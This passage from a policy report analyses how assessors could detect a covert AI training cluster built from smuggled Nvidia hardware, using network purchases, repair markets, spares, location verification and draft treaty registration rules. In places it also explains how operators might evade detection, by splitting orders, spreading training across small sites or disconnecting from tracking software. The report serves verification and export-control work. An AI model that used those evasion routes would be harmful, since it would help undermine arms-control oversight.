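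Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, but the operator doesn't have to pretrain one. Prime Intellect began with QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download. So even if an assessor finds too few switches for pretraining, the accelerators may still be useful for reinforcement learning.

### What a shortage of network parts would cost

The table applies these results to the example cluster, assuming H100s. The times compare each network with a full-speed one.

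| Network | Time for the same result | Size of model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower NVLink, full-speed scale-out network | About the same, after much engineering | Hundreds of billions of parameters | DeepSeek V3, on 2,048 GPUs |
| One 400-gigabit port per server | 1.4 to 2 times as long for 70 billion parameters | Large, but poorly suited to experts spread over many servers | Calculation |
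| Eight fast groups with slow links between them | The same to 1.5 times as long | Whatever 2,048 accelerators can hold | Tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters |
| Single servers with slow links between them | Perhaps 4 times as long | About 40 billion parameters | Extrapolation from much smaller numbers of groups |

Few operators with a cluster in one building would have to rely on internet connections. Ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet is easy to buy, and with 100 local steps between exchanges, it would cut the time spent on exchanges for the 70-billion-parameter model from 20 months to six days. Slow links would then matter less than the drift between groups and the memory in each server.

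The main financial cost of a poor network is the accelerators' lost time. If the network triples the computing needed, 16,384 accelerators do the work of about 5,500. At legal prices, the operator would waste roughly $260 million worth of servers to save about $123 million on networking and storage. A training run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's would take nearly seven months instead of ten weeks, if the model fit at all. The extra electricity would cost only about $7.5 million.

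An operator who starts with a weak network therefore has good reason to keep looking for switches and transceivers, even at twice the normal price. Those purchases may come months after the accelerators disappear, so the assessor should continue to watch for them.

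## Judge whether the cluster could be kept running

Parts fail every day in a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, so the operator also needs spares, repairs and software updates. Nvidia argues that buyers of smuggled hardware can't get them.

Nvidia has made this argument since at least July 2025, when a spokesperson dismissed data centres built from smuggled products as uneconomic and technically unsound (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’*, 2025). The company also called using restricted products without its support "a nonstarter" (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). In June 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told shareholders that smugglers would struggle to get the hardware working at all (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

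Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, because Congress has less reason to restrict its exports if smuggled chips are useless. Its position on the amount of smuggling has also shifted. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) quotes a senior House Republican who said in a December 2026 interview that Huang had "recanted" his claim of little or no smuggling into China. Two days later, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He didn't concede that the computers work well there, so whether they do needs a separate test.

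### How often large clusters fail

Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s is still the closest published match to the example. *Mycroft* (2025) reports that the run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. After each interruption, the operator has to restart from a checkpoint. At the same rate, a ten-week run on the example cluster would stop about 540 times.

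*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) has newer figures from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Faults in the fast memory attached to each GPU caused 22.9%, and faults in the GPU's calculating circuits caused 7.4%. Calculating faults were once the top cause, but Meta's engineers fixed some of them and began removing faulty GPUs quickly. Despite the interruptions, the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

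Less experienced operators do much worse. Meta had to restart its OPT-175B training run on 992 A100s more than 105 times, or once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At that rate per GPU, the example cluster would stop every 50 minutes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that failures took up 56% of that run's training time.

The time lost to faults depends on how quickly the operator recovers. At Llama 3's failure rate, losing ten minutes per fault, including any work lost since the last checkpoint, would waste about 5% of the cluster's time, and losing an hour would waste about a quarter. Good recovery software and experienced staff therefore matter a lot, but they don't have to come from Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers wrote most of their own software for a cluster of about 10,000 A100s.

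Some faults slow or corrupt a run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements showing that slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. In silent data corruption, a GPU produces wrong results without reporting an error. Meta blamed this for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The same paper warns that heavy training can expose defects that factory tests miss. An operator with second-hand or repaired GPUs would need to test them longer than usual.

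### A year's supply of spares

Most interruptions can be fixed without replacing a part. *SAKURAONE* (2026) lists 21 faults in an 800-GPU cluster, including nine in GPUs and four in the NVLink and PCI Express hardware inside the servers. Restarting the server fixed most of them within minutes. Only three needed the vendor's help to replace a part: a GPU tray, an NVLink module and a transceiver. These replacements took days to weeks to arrive, so even a customer with full support has to manage without them for a while.

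At the Llama 3 rate, the example cluster would have about 2,830 interruptions a year. In Meta's newer data, faults in the GPU's memory, calculating circuits and temperature hardware account for about 32% of the total, or 900 of the example cluster's interruptions. If each of these ruined an accelerator, the operator would need 900 spares a year, or 5.5% of the stock. If only one in nine did, as with the GPU faults at SAKURAONE, 100 would be enough.

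Sources in the Chinese chip trade gave a much higher rate. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, BNN Bloomberg reports, which would mean 3,300 to 8,200 repairs a year. Some of the GPUs they had in mind had already run around the clock for years, so the rate is probably too high for new hardware, but it may be realistic for used A100s or H100s.

For the network, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites failure rates from Alibaba. Each month, 0.057% of the links between network cards and their first switches failed, and 0.051% of those switches crashed or had critical errors. Applying these rates to all 49,152 cables and 1,280 switches in the network gives about 340 failed links and eight failed switches a year. *MCCL* assumes, for illustration, that a link lasts five years on average, which would mean 9,800 failed links a year, nearly 30 times Alibaba's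 rate.

A failed link may need a new cable, a new transceiver or only cleaning. The table assumes the worst case, in which every failed link needs both a new cable and a new twin-port transceiver.

| Part | Number installed | Replacements or repairs per year, lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16,384 | 100 to 900 | 3,300 to 8,200 |
| Optical transceivers | 49,152 | 340 | 9,800 |
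| Cables | 49,152 | 340 | 9,800 |
| Switches | 1,280 | 8 | No separate estimate |

The servers' other parts fail too. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many failures needed vendor repair. If those rates are per server, about 40 to 100 of the 2,048 servers would fail each month. Fans, power supplies and ordinary memory are easy to buy, so the accelerators and NVLink parts are the main concern.

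An operator could finish a large training run without repairing any accelerators. At the highest failure rate in the table, about 1,600 would fail in ten weeks. Keeping a tenth of the stock as spares would cover those failures but make the run about 11% longer. At 900 failures a year, about 170 would fail in the same period, and keeping 1% or 2% as spares would be enough.

For this to work, technicians must be able to move working modules from one baseboard to another. If 900 accelerators failed at random over a year, about 730 of the 2,048 servers would lose at least one. If technicians grouped the failed modules onto as few boards as possible, only about 113 servers would be out of use. Technicians who could only replace whole boards would need far more spares.

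### Repair without Nvidia

Nvidia normally gives a three-year warranty and usually replaces a defective GPU. It can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and its spokesman John Rizzo told reporters in November 2025 that it doesn't (TechSpot quotes him). Losing the warranty adds a modest cost. At about $22,500 per accelerator, as implied by the price of the Gatekeeper baseboards, 900 replacements a year would cost about $20 million, or about 5% of what a legal buyer pays for 2,048 servers.

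At the higher failure rates, buying replacements would cost up to $185 million a year, and repair would become worthwhile. In July 2025 BNN Bloomberg described around a dozen small Chinese companies that repair banned Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second company said it could repair up to 200 a month for about 10% of a GPU's original price.

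These two companies alone could repair 700 GPUs a month, slightly more than the example cluster would need at the highest rate in the table. At 900 failures a year, the cluster would send out 75 GPUs a month for repair. Repair is legal in China, though the companies' owners asked reporters not to name them.

The companies test software, repair fans and circuit boards, diagnose memory faults and replace broken parts. The shops that Gamers Nexus described could also move a GPU chip from a dead board to a working one. But nobody outside Nvidia's supply chain can make a new H100 chip, so the shops depend on salvaged ones.

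Memory faults, the largest GPU problem in Meta's newer data, are probably the hardest to repair. An H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, and a small workshop is unlikely to have the equipment to replace it. It is unclear what the workshops' memory repairs involve. The GPU can work around some small faults by substituting spare rows of memory, a feature that *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) credits with making A100s more reliable.

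There is also little evidence about newer hardware. The workshops' owners supplied the figures for volumes and prices, which predate most Blackwell smuggling. A liquid-cooled NVL72 rack has many parts that an H100 repairer would never have handled. Replacements also cost more. By June 2026, a B300 server sold for about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price, according to The Next Web.

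Some Chinese companies can still get official service for equipment outside China. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that extended licence requirements to the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it didn't cut off servicing of installed servers, as The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* explains. A subsidiary in Malaysia that bought its servers before the guidance may therefore be able to get them serviced more easily than an operator in China with the same servers. Congress is considering stricter rules for chipmaking machines. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, Faisal reports.

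### Which software needs Nvidia's permission

Most of the programs needed to train a model on Nvidia accelerators are free to download, and they run without proof that the buyer obtained the hardware legally. Nvidia charges mainly for support, management tools and some updates.

| Software or service | How an operator gets it |
|---|---|
| GPU drivers, CUDA (Nvidia's programming tools) and NCCL | Free public downloads |
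| Fabric Manager, which sets up the NVSwitch links on a baseboard | Free public download |
| Drivers and firmware for Nvidia network cards | Free public downloads |
| Basic InfiniBand management, such as OpenSM | Free, open source |
| UFM, Nvidia's full InfiniBand management suite | Paid licence |
| Updates for InfiniBand switches | Usually a customer support account |
| Baseboard and server firmware | Usually the server maker, sometimes with an account |
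| Ethernet switch software | Open source (SONiC) or the switch maker's licence |
| Troubleshooting and returns of faulty network parts | Paid contract |

An InfiniBand network won't work without a subnet manager, the program that assigns addresses and routes. OpenSM does this job, so an operator without UFM could still run the network, but with less convenience and monitoring. Ethernet doesn't need a subnet manager, and SAKURAONE shows that an open Ethernet network can support LLM training on 800 GPUs.

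Fault detection also works without a support contract. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster whose operators found faults mainly through the numbered error codes that Nvidia's driver writes to the server's log. Someone still has to watch for these codes. In the cluster that *Story of Two GPUs* examined, one memory error continued for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it. Errors in the GPU's built-in control processor nearly always made the GPU unusable until staff restarted the server.

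Firmware is the more serious dependency, because the version a replacement board needs may be available only from the server maker. Nvidia or its authorised resellers provide the paid services described in Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* and *GPU Expert Support*, and the GPU package includes software maintenance and updates. An operator can put off many updates by keeping a set of versions that works, especially if the cluster isn't connected to the internet, but would then have to deal with new bugs without Nvidia's help.

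Nvidia could require accounts for future drivers, but copies already downloaded would keep working on the GPUs they support. The requirement would be a stronger control for a new generation of accelerators, because they can't run on the old drivers.

Nvidia's argument is therefore strongest for newly released racks run by an inexperienced operator, and weak for H100 servers in China. The repair companies have customers because people there have been running banned H100s and A100s for years. If the disputed reports about DeepSeek are right, its engineers also run smuggled Blackwell servers. An operator in a country without a repair industry would have to keep more spares or send broken parts abroad.

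### Location verification

Nvidia could also make diversion easier to notice by checking where its accelerators are. Its tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, collects data from servers and measures how long messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

The time an accelerator takes to reply to a server at a known place limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the accelerator is at most 100 kilometres away. Network delays make it seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive faster than light allows. The reply must also carry a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity, or another machine could answer in its place.

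Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States. The Commerce Department would use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), but Nvidia hasn't given a start date. The tool now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), but Megaspeed alone imported more than that.

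US law doesn't yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act would require them in some form, and by early December 2026 it was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed its inclusion on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)), and Faisal reports that his approval was the last one needed.

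The act may be weaker than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators, but periodic site inspections could count as one. Rehman objects that a company could prepare for inspections unless they came at random or on short notice. The alleged use of replica servers in the Supermicro case supports that concern.

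Industry accounts differ on whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

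Location verification would do little to stop a cluster from running on hardware that has already been smuggled. Nvidia describes its Fleet Intelligence software as a way to see where GPUs are, monitor their health and verify their integrity, none of which involves switching them off. An operator who controls the servers can choose not to install the software, or can disconnect the cluster from the internet, and training would continue.

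A reporting system is mainly useful as an early warning for accelerators that a legal buyer has enrolled. If 16,384 of them stopped reporting, an auditor could ask to see them within days, while the operator was still looking for switches, transceivers and a building. A broken connection or a routine shutdown would look the same at first, so someone would have to visit the site.

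## Rank the parts and decide which purchases to watch

An assessor can't follow every sale of data-centre equipment, so the last step is to pick the purchases most likely to reveal a cluster. These are the few that the operator has to make and would find hard to hide.

### Six tests

How hard a part is to obtain covertly depends mainly on:

- how many companies make it, because one company can check its own sales but twenty would have to share their records
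- whether it comes inside a server, since an operator with complete servers then never has to order it
- whether exporters need a licence to send it to China
- how much of it ordinary businesses buy
- whether something else can do the same job
- whether anyone can see it once the cluster is running

| Part | Makers | Inside a server? | Licence for China | Ordinary trade | Substitute | Visible in use |
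|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboards and NVSwitch chips | Nvidia and a few factories | Yes, with SXM modules | Yes, or probably if empty | Almost none | Poor | No |
| Rack-scale NVLink parts | Nvidia and very few factories | Only in a complete rack | Unclear if sold alone | Almost none | Poor | No |
| InfiniBand switches | Almost only Nvidia | No | Depends on classification | Moderate | Ethernet | No |
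| Ethernet switches | Many | No | Usually not | Very large | Older or slower models | No |
| Network cards | Mostly four American companies | Usually | Usually not | Large | Other brands, or fewer cards per server | No |
| Optical transceivers | Many, especially in China | No | No | Very large | Copper for short links, or slower models | No |
| Transformers | Many | No | Mostly not | Very large | A site that already has them | Yes, usually outdoors |
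| Liquid cooling | Many | Partly | Mostly not | Large | Air, for H100s but not for GB200 racks | Sometimes |

### The ranking

The next table ranks the parts by how hard they are to obtain covertly, with 1 the hardest. The rankings are judgements, because nobody publishes records of failed purchases. Each part is ranked as if the operator needs it and has to buy it separately.

| Part | Operator in China, today | State without an electronics industry, today | Either one, if supplier states enforce an agreement | Confidence |
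|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack-scale NVLink parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | High |
| Baseboards and NVSwitch chips | 2 | 2 | 2 | High |
| InfiniBand switches | 3 | 3 | 3 | Moderate |
| Ethernet switches | 5 | 5 | 4 | Low |
| Network cards | 4 | 7 | 5 | Low |
| Optical transceivers | 6 | 4 | 6 | Moderate |
| Liquid cooling | 7 | 6 | 7 | Low |
| Transformers | 8 | 8 | 8 | High |

Rack-scale NVLink parts and baseboards rank above the other parts in every column because Nvidia designs them and almost nobody outside its supply chain has a normal reason to order them. It is less certain which of the two should rank first. Baseboards come second because a black market for them already exists, though the boards sold there nearly always come with GPUs.

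InfiniBand switches are third because Nvidia sells nearly all of them, though the second-hand market keeps the confidence at moderate.

How high Ethernet switches rank depends on who enforces the rules. Today buyers can choose among many brands, and Chinese buyers can choose domestic ones. Under a joint agreement, governments could count the switch chips, which only a few companies design. That would be much easier than tracking every finished switch. Confidence in this approach is low because nobody has tried it and older switches would still work.

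Network cards rank fourth in China mainly because domestic companies supply most of the other parts. In a country that imports all the parts, network cards are among the easier ones to get because they are small and online resellers stock them.

A Chinese operator can easily buy transceivers from the world's largest makers. For a small importing state, they rank fourth because 49,152 of them would stand out among its normal imports. Under joint enforcement, they fall below switches and cards because many factories make them and telephone companies buy the same types.

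Liquid cooling is harder for the small state than for China because the state would need foreign specialists to install it. The ranking matters only for racks and liquid-cooled servers. Transformers rank last everywhere because so many ordinary buyers need them.

### Which purchases would reveal a cluster

An operator is least likely to need the parts that are hardest to get, because most known smuggled accelerators were in complete servers or racks. The operator would mainly have to buy switches, transceivers and cables.

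An order for empty baseboards or NVLink switch trays is therefore the strongest signal and the rarest, but watching for one takes little effort. For a stock of complete servers, the purchase to watch is fast switches, counting InfiniBand and Ethernet together so that a change of technology doesn't hide the order. Transceiver orders can then help show whether the switches are for one large cluster.

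Power and cooling orders are too ordinary to start an investigation, but they can help to check a site that the assessor already suspects.

### What nuclear inspectors learned from purchases

Governments already watch purchases for signs of secret nuclear programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies use informants, intercept shipments and share information about nuclear-related trade. The Iran nuclear deal went further and required Iran to report a wide range of such purchases to an oversight body.

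Baker gives the example of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor, the Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries and never took the rest of the order.

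Barite has ordinary uses, so the purchase alone proved little. The timing and the contradiction in the paperwork made it suspicious. An assessor can look for the same signs in a switch order. For example, a buyer might claim to run a telephone network but have the switches sent to a warehouse with a new substation.

The barite records helped confirm a suspicion, though, rather than start the investigation. Western intelligence agencies had already told the IAEA about the suspected reactor, after Israel bombed it. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's routine procedures prompted none of those investigations. Three began mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips, and the fourth was in Iraq, where the IAEA had special powers after the Gulf War.

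Baker sketches a system for AI that would monitor purchases of equipment for building and operating data centres. Satellites would also look for undeclared sites, and inspectors could visit nearly any suspicious location through what arms-control treaties call challenge inspections. Baker presents the system as a demonstration that reliable checks are possible, but does not recommend it.

### Whether to track chips or the equipment around them

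Later proposals mostly give priority to the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each needing only about 6 megawatts. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a state determined to break an agreement could afford it. More than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to non-AI computing, so checks on data centres in general would mostly catch innocent owners. AI chips are easier to track from the start because they come from fewer than 20 factories. Their owners would also have to record the chips and their locations in a central registry.

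This argument is strong for new chips but less useful for accelerators that have already gone missing, because their tracking failed or never existed. In those cases, the assessor has to look for something else the operator must buy.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses scepticism about relying on such purchases. It recommends following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. It treats information from data-centre suppliers, financial audits and searches for hidden clusters as supplements, because they have a narrow scope or because a violator could get around them even if inspectors applied them well.

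The paper also explains how a weak method can support a stronger one. A state might build a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, but it would probably need help from one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and someone there might report it. Purchase monitoring could have the same effect, because an operator who avoids Nvidia's records by having a factory copy NVLink parts would have to trust that factory's engineers not to report the work.

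*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that customs officers look for a sudden rise in imports of GPUs or other critical components beyond what a region's declared data centres need. Banks would report large or unusual purchases, and governments would compare these reports with the customs data.

Both ideas have precedents. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and one such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme, leading to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. These examples show that the methods can work, but arms have far fewer innocent buyers than switches. Wasil and colleagues note that a violator could also hide behind shell companies, use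 older chips or make chips domestically.

### The registration threshold

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed rules. It would require registering any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over a network. Three H100 servers in one building or a single NVL72 rack would therefore need to be registered.

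The drafters set the limit at 16 H100s partly based on how long a small cluster takes to train a model. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which the agreement would require approval and monitoring. They would take two years to reach 10^24, above which the agreement would ban training. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The drafters expect enforcement at this level to be hard and would consider lowering the limit to eight.

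The memory limit was added later to close a gap described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a paper from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work. Under the original rule, an evader could have trained a model across many small sites, each below the limit on computing power.

Memory matters because older chips can provide more of it for the same computing power. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, but their 4,000 GB of memory is enough to train a model with 250 billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. The new limit allows 1,280 GB, enough for 80 billion. In MIRI's simulations, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and increases the number of sites needed fivefold. These results are uncertain because the simulator extrapolates from experiments to much larger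 runs than anyone has tried.

The threshold would also make switch purchases more informative. One 64-port switch can connect 64 accelerators at one port each, four times as many H100s as the threshold allows. Anyone lawfully using several such switches to connect AI chips would almost certainly be on the register. An unregistered buyer of hundreds of switches would need to show that they were for ordinary computers.

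### Records the agreement would collect

Each country would submit its register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Besides the chips' type, number, location and serial numbers, the register must list the "associated interconnects". Inspectors could therefore compare a site's switches with its declared accelerators.

To find undeclared clusters, governments would obtain several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. International inspectors could check samples of these records and interview people who build data centres, including hardware sellers and cooling technicians.

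Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" to include networking, power and cooling equipment, but their duty to monitor sales covers only AI chips. Their list of companies that would hand over records omits switch and transceiver makers. Adding the main designers of fast switch chips would be a modest extension, since there are few of them, and it would help with servers that disappeared before the agreement began.

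The drafters rate how useful each method would be to international inspectors for clusters of different sizes.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Not useful |
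| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The drafters based the ratings on their own judgement and gave no test results. The ratings for images seem optimistic for a site like the example, because analysts have trouble finding 30-megawatt sites unless they already have an address. The rating for supply-chain records is easier to defend, since a sale leaves the same kind of record however small the cluster is. But that rating depends on honest records, and smugglers' customers rarely appear in them under their own names.

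### An order for 1,280 switches

Suppose the operator buys the standard network for the example cluster, with 1,280 switches and 49,152 twin-port transceivers, for about $123 million.

This order would be hard to spot in customs statistics. Most countries record switches, routers and Wi-Fi equipment under one international code, 8517.62, and usually put optical transceivers there too. The table shows how much the order would add to a country's imports under that code. The import totals are round numbers chosen for illustration.

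| Normal yearly imports under the code | Increase if the order arrives in one month | Increase if it arrives evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 12% of a normal month | 1% |
| $1.2 billion | 123% | 10% |
| $120 million | 1,230% | 103% |

In the largest market, ordinary month-to-month changes could easily hide the order. In the smallest, the order would double the year's imports even if the deliveries were spread out. In the middle one, whether it stood out would depend on the timing of the deliveries. A new mobile-phone network or a legal data centre could cause a similar jump in any of these markets, so the customs officer would still need to find out who the buyer was.

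For a Chinese operator who bought from domestic companies, customs records would show nothing.

Governments could improve the statistics by adding digits to the international code, as many countries already do. A separate national code for switches that handle at least 25.6 terabits per second would exclude office and home equipment. Governments should record capacity as well as the number of units, because a network of 192 of the newest switches has 85% fewer units than one built from older switches but only 40% less total capacity.

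Supplier records allow a better test, because the assessor can compare a buyer's switches with its accelerators. Suppose a company has declared 4,096 accelerators and bought 1,280 64-port switches. A full-speed network for the declared accelerators needs 320 of them, and storage might need another 65. That leaves about 900 switches, enough to connect about 11,500 more accelerators. The company may have a legitimate use for them, such as connecting thousands of ordinary servers, which an inspector can ask to see.

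Transceiver orders give a little more evidence of what a buyer is building. Nvidia's full-speed design for 16,384 accelerators uses about 38 twin-port transceivers per switch. An order for short-range transceivers near that ratio would fit a training cluster better than a telephone network whose switches are many kilometres apart.

This comparison works best for InfiniBand, because Nvidia sells both the switches and most of the accelerators. Nvidia could search its own records for customers whose switch purchases are much larger than their GPU purchases. For Ethernet, an authority would have to combine records from many sellers, and no government or agreement requires that for ordinary switches.

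### False alarms and hidden orders

Honest buyers would far outnumber covert ones, so most flagged orders could be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 buyers a year place network orders this large and one is building a covert cluster. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest buyers would give about 50 false alarms and, at best, catch one real cluster. Applying a second test with the same error rate to the flagged buyers would cut the false alarms to two or three, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Transceiver orders wouldn't work as the second test, because honest buyers of switches need them too. Checking whether the buyer's electricity use fits its business would be better.

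False alarms also matter less if the first response is mild. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors start by asking for clarification, then move to a focused investigation. If doubts remain, they could demand closer checks, a temporary pause in the use of a cluster or limited penalties. Most honest companies could answer the initial request with a floor plan and a list of servers.

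Stockpiles are harder to deal with, because an operator may have bought the switches years before anyone began watching, and switches last for years with few failures. Old sales records would help if the sellers kept them. A stockpile also loses value over time, because newer accelerators use faster ports.

An agreement could create new stockpiles of switches. If governments banned large training runs, many legal clusters would no longer need full-speed networks. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 3,900 switches if each has 128 ports, enough for six clusters like the example. The draft agreement would also let its technical body limit the bandwidth between chips so that they could run finished models but not train new ones efficiently, which would free more switches. The draft forbids owners to resell parts of decommissioned AI chips without permission but has no such rule for switches.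 The agreement could close this gap by requiring owners to report what happens to surplus network equipment.

Domestic production is the main weakness of watching purchases in China. If a private company built the cluster, the Chinese government could search its suppliers' records. If the government itself built it, the violator would hold those records. China would have the same worry about American suppliers. Scher and colleagues therefore allow each side to use its own intelligence agencies and to request challenge inspections. Purchase records would then be most useful for catching a false statement, as in the barite case.

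An operator can also split an order among several companies so that each purchase looks normal. Investigators can respond by adding up purchases that share a delivery address, funding source or installation company. Splitting also lets more people know about part of the scheme. It works better against customs officers who see one shipment at a time than against an authority with records from several suppliers. Most assessors today are closer to the customs officers' position.

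The last objection is that an operator might not buy fast switches at all. The operator could split the example's H100s among 1,024 small sites, each with 16 chips in two servers that could be connected directly by cable. The sites could train a model together over the internet, although slowly and only if the model fit in each site's memory. Such a network would break the draft agreement without any large purchase of network equipment.

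MIRI replies that secret training at frontier scale would take tens of thousands of sites, and that technicians would have to visit each one. Any technician might report the operation, and inspecting one site might reveal its connections to others. This reply is less convincing for the example, which needs far fewer sites and people. But each of its 1,024 sites would still need a lease, an internet connection and an electricity account, and would draw more than 20 kilowatts day and night.
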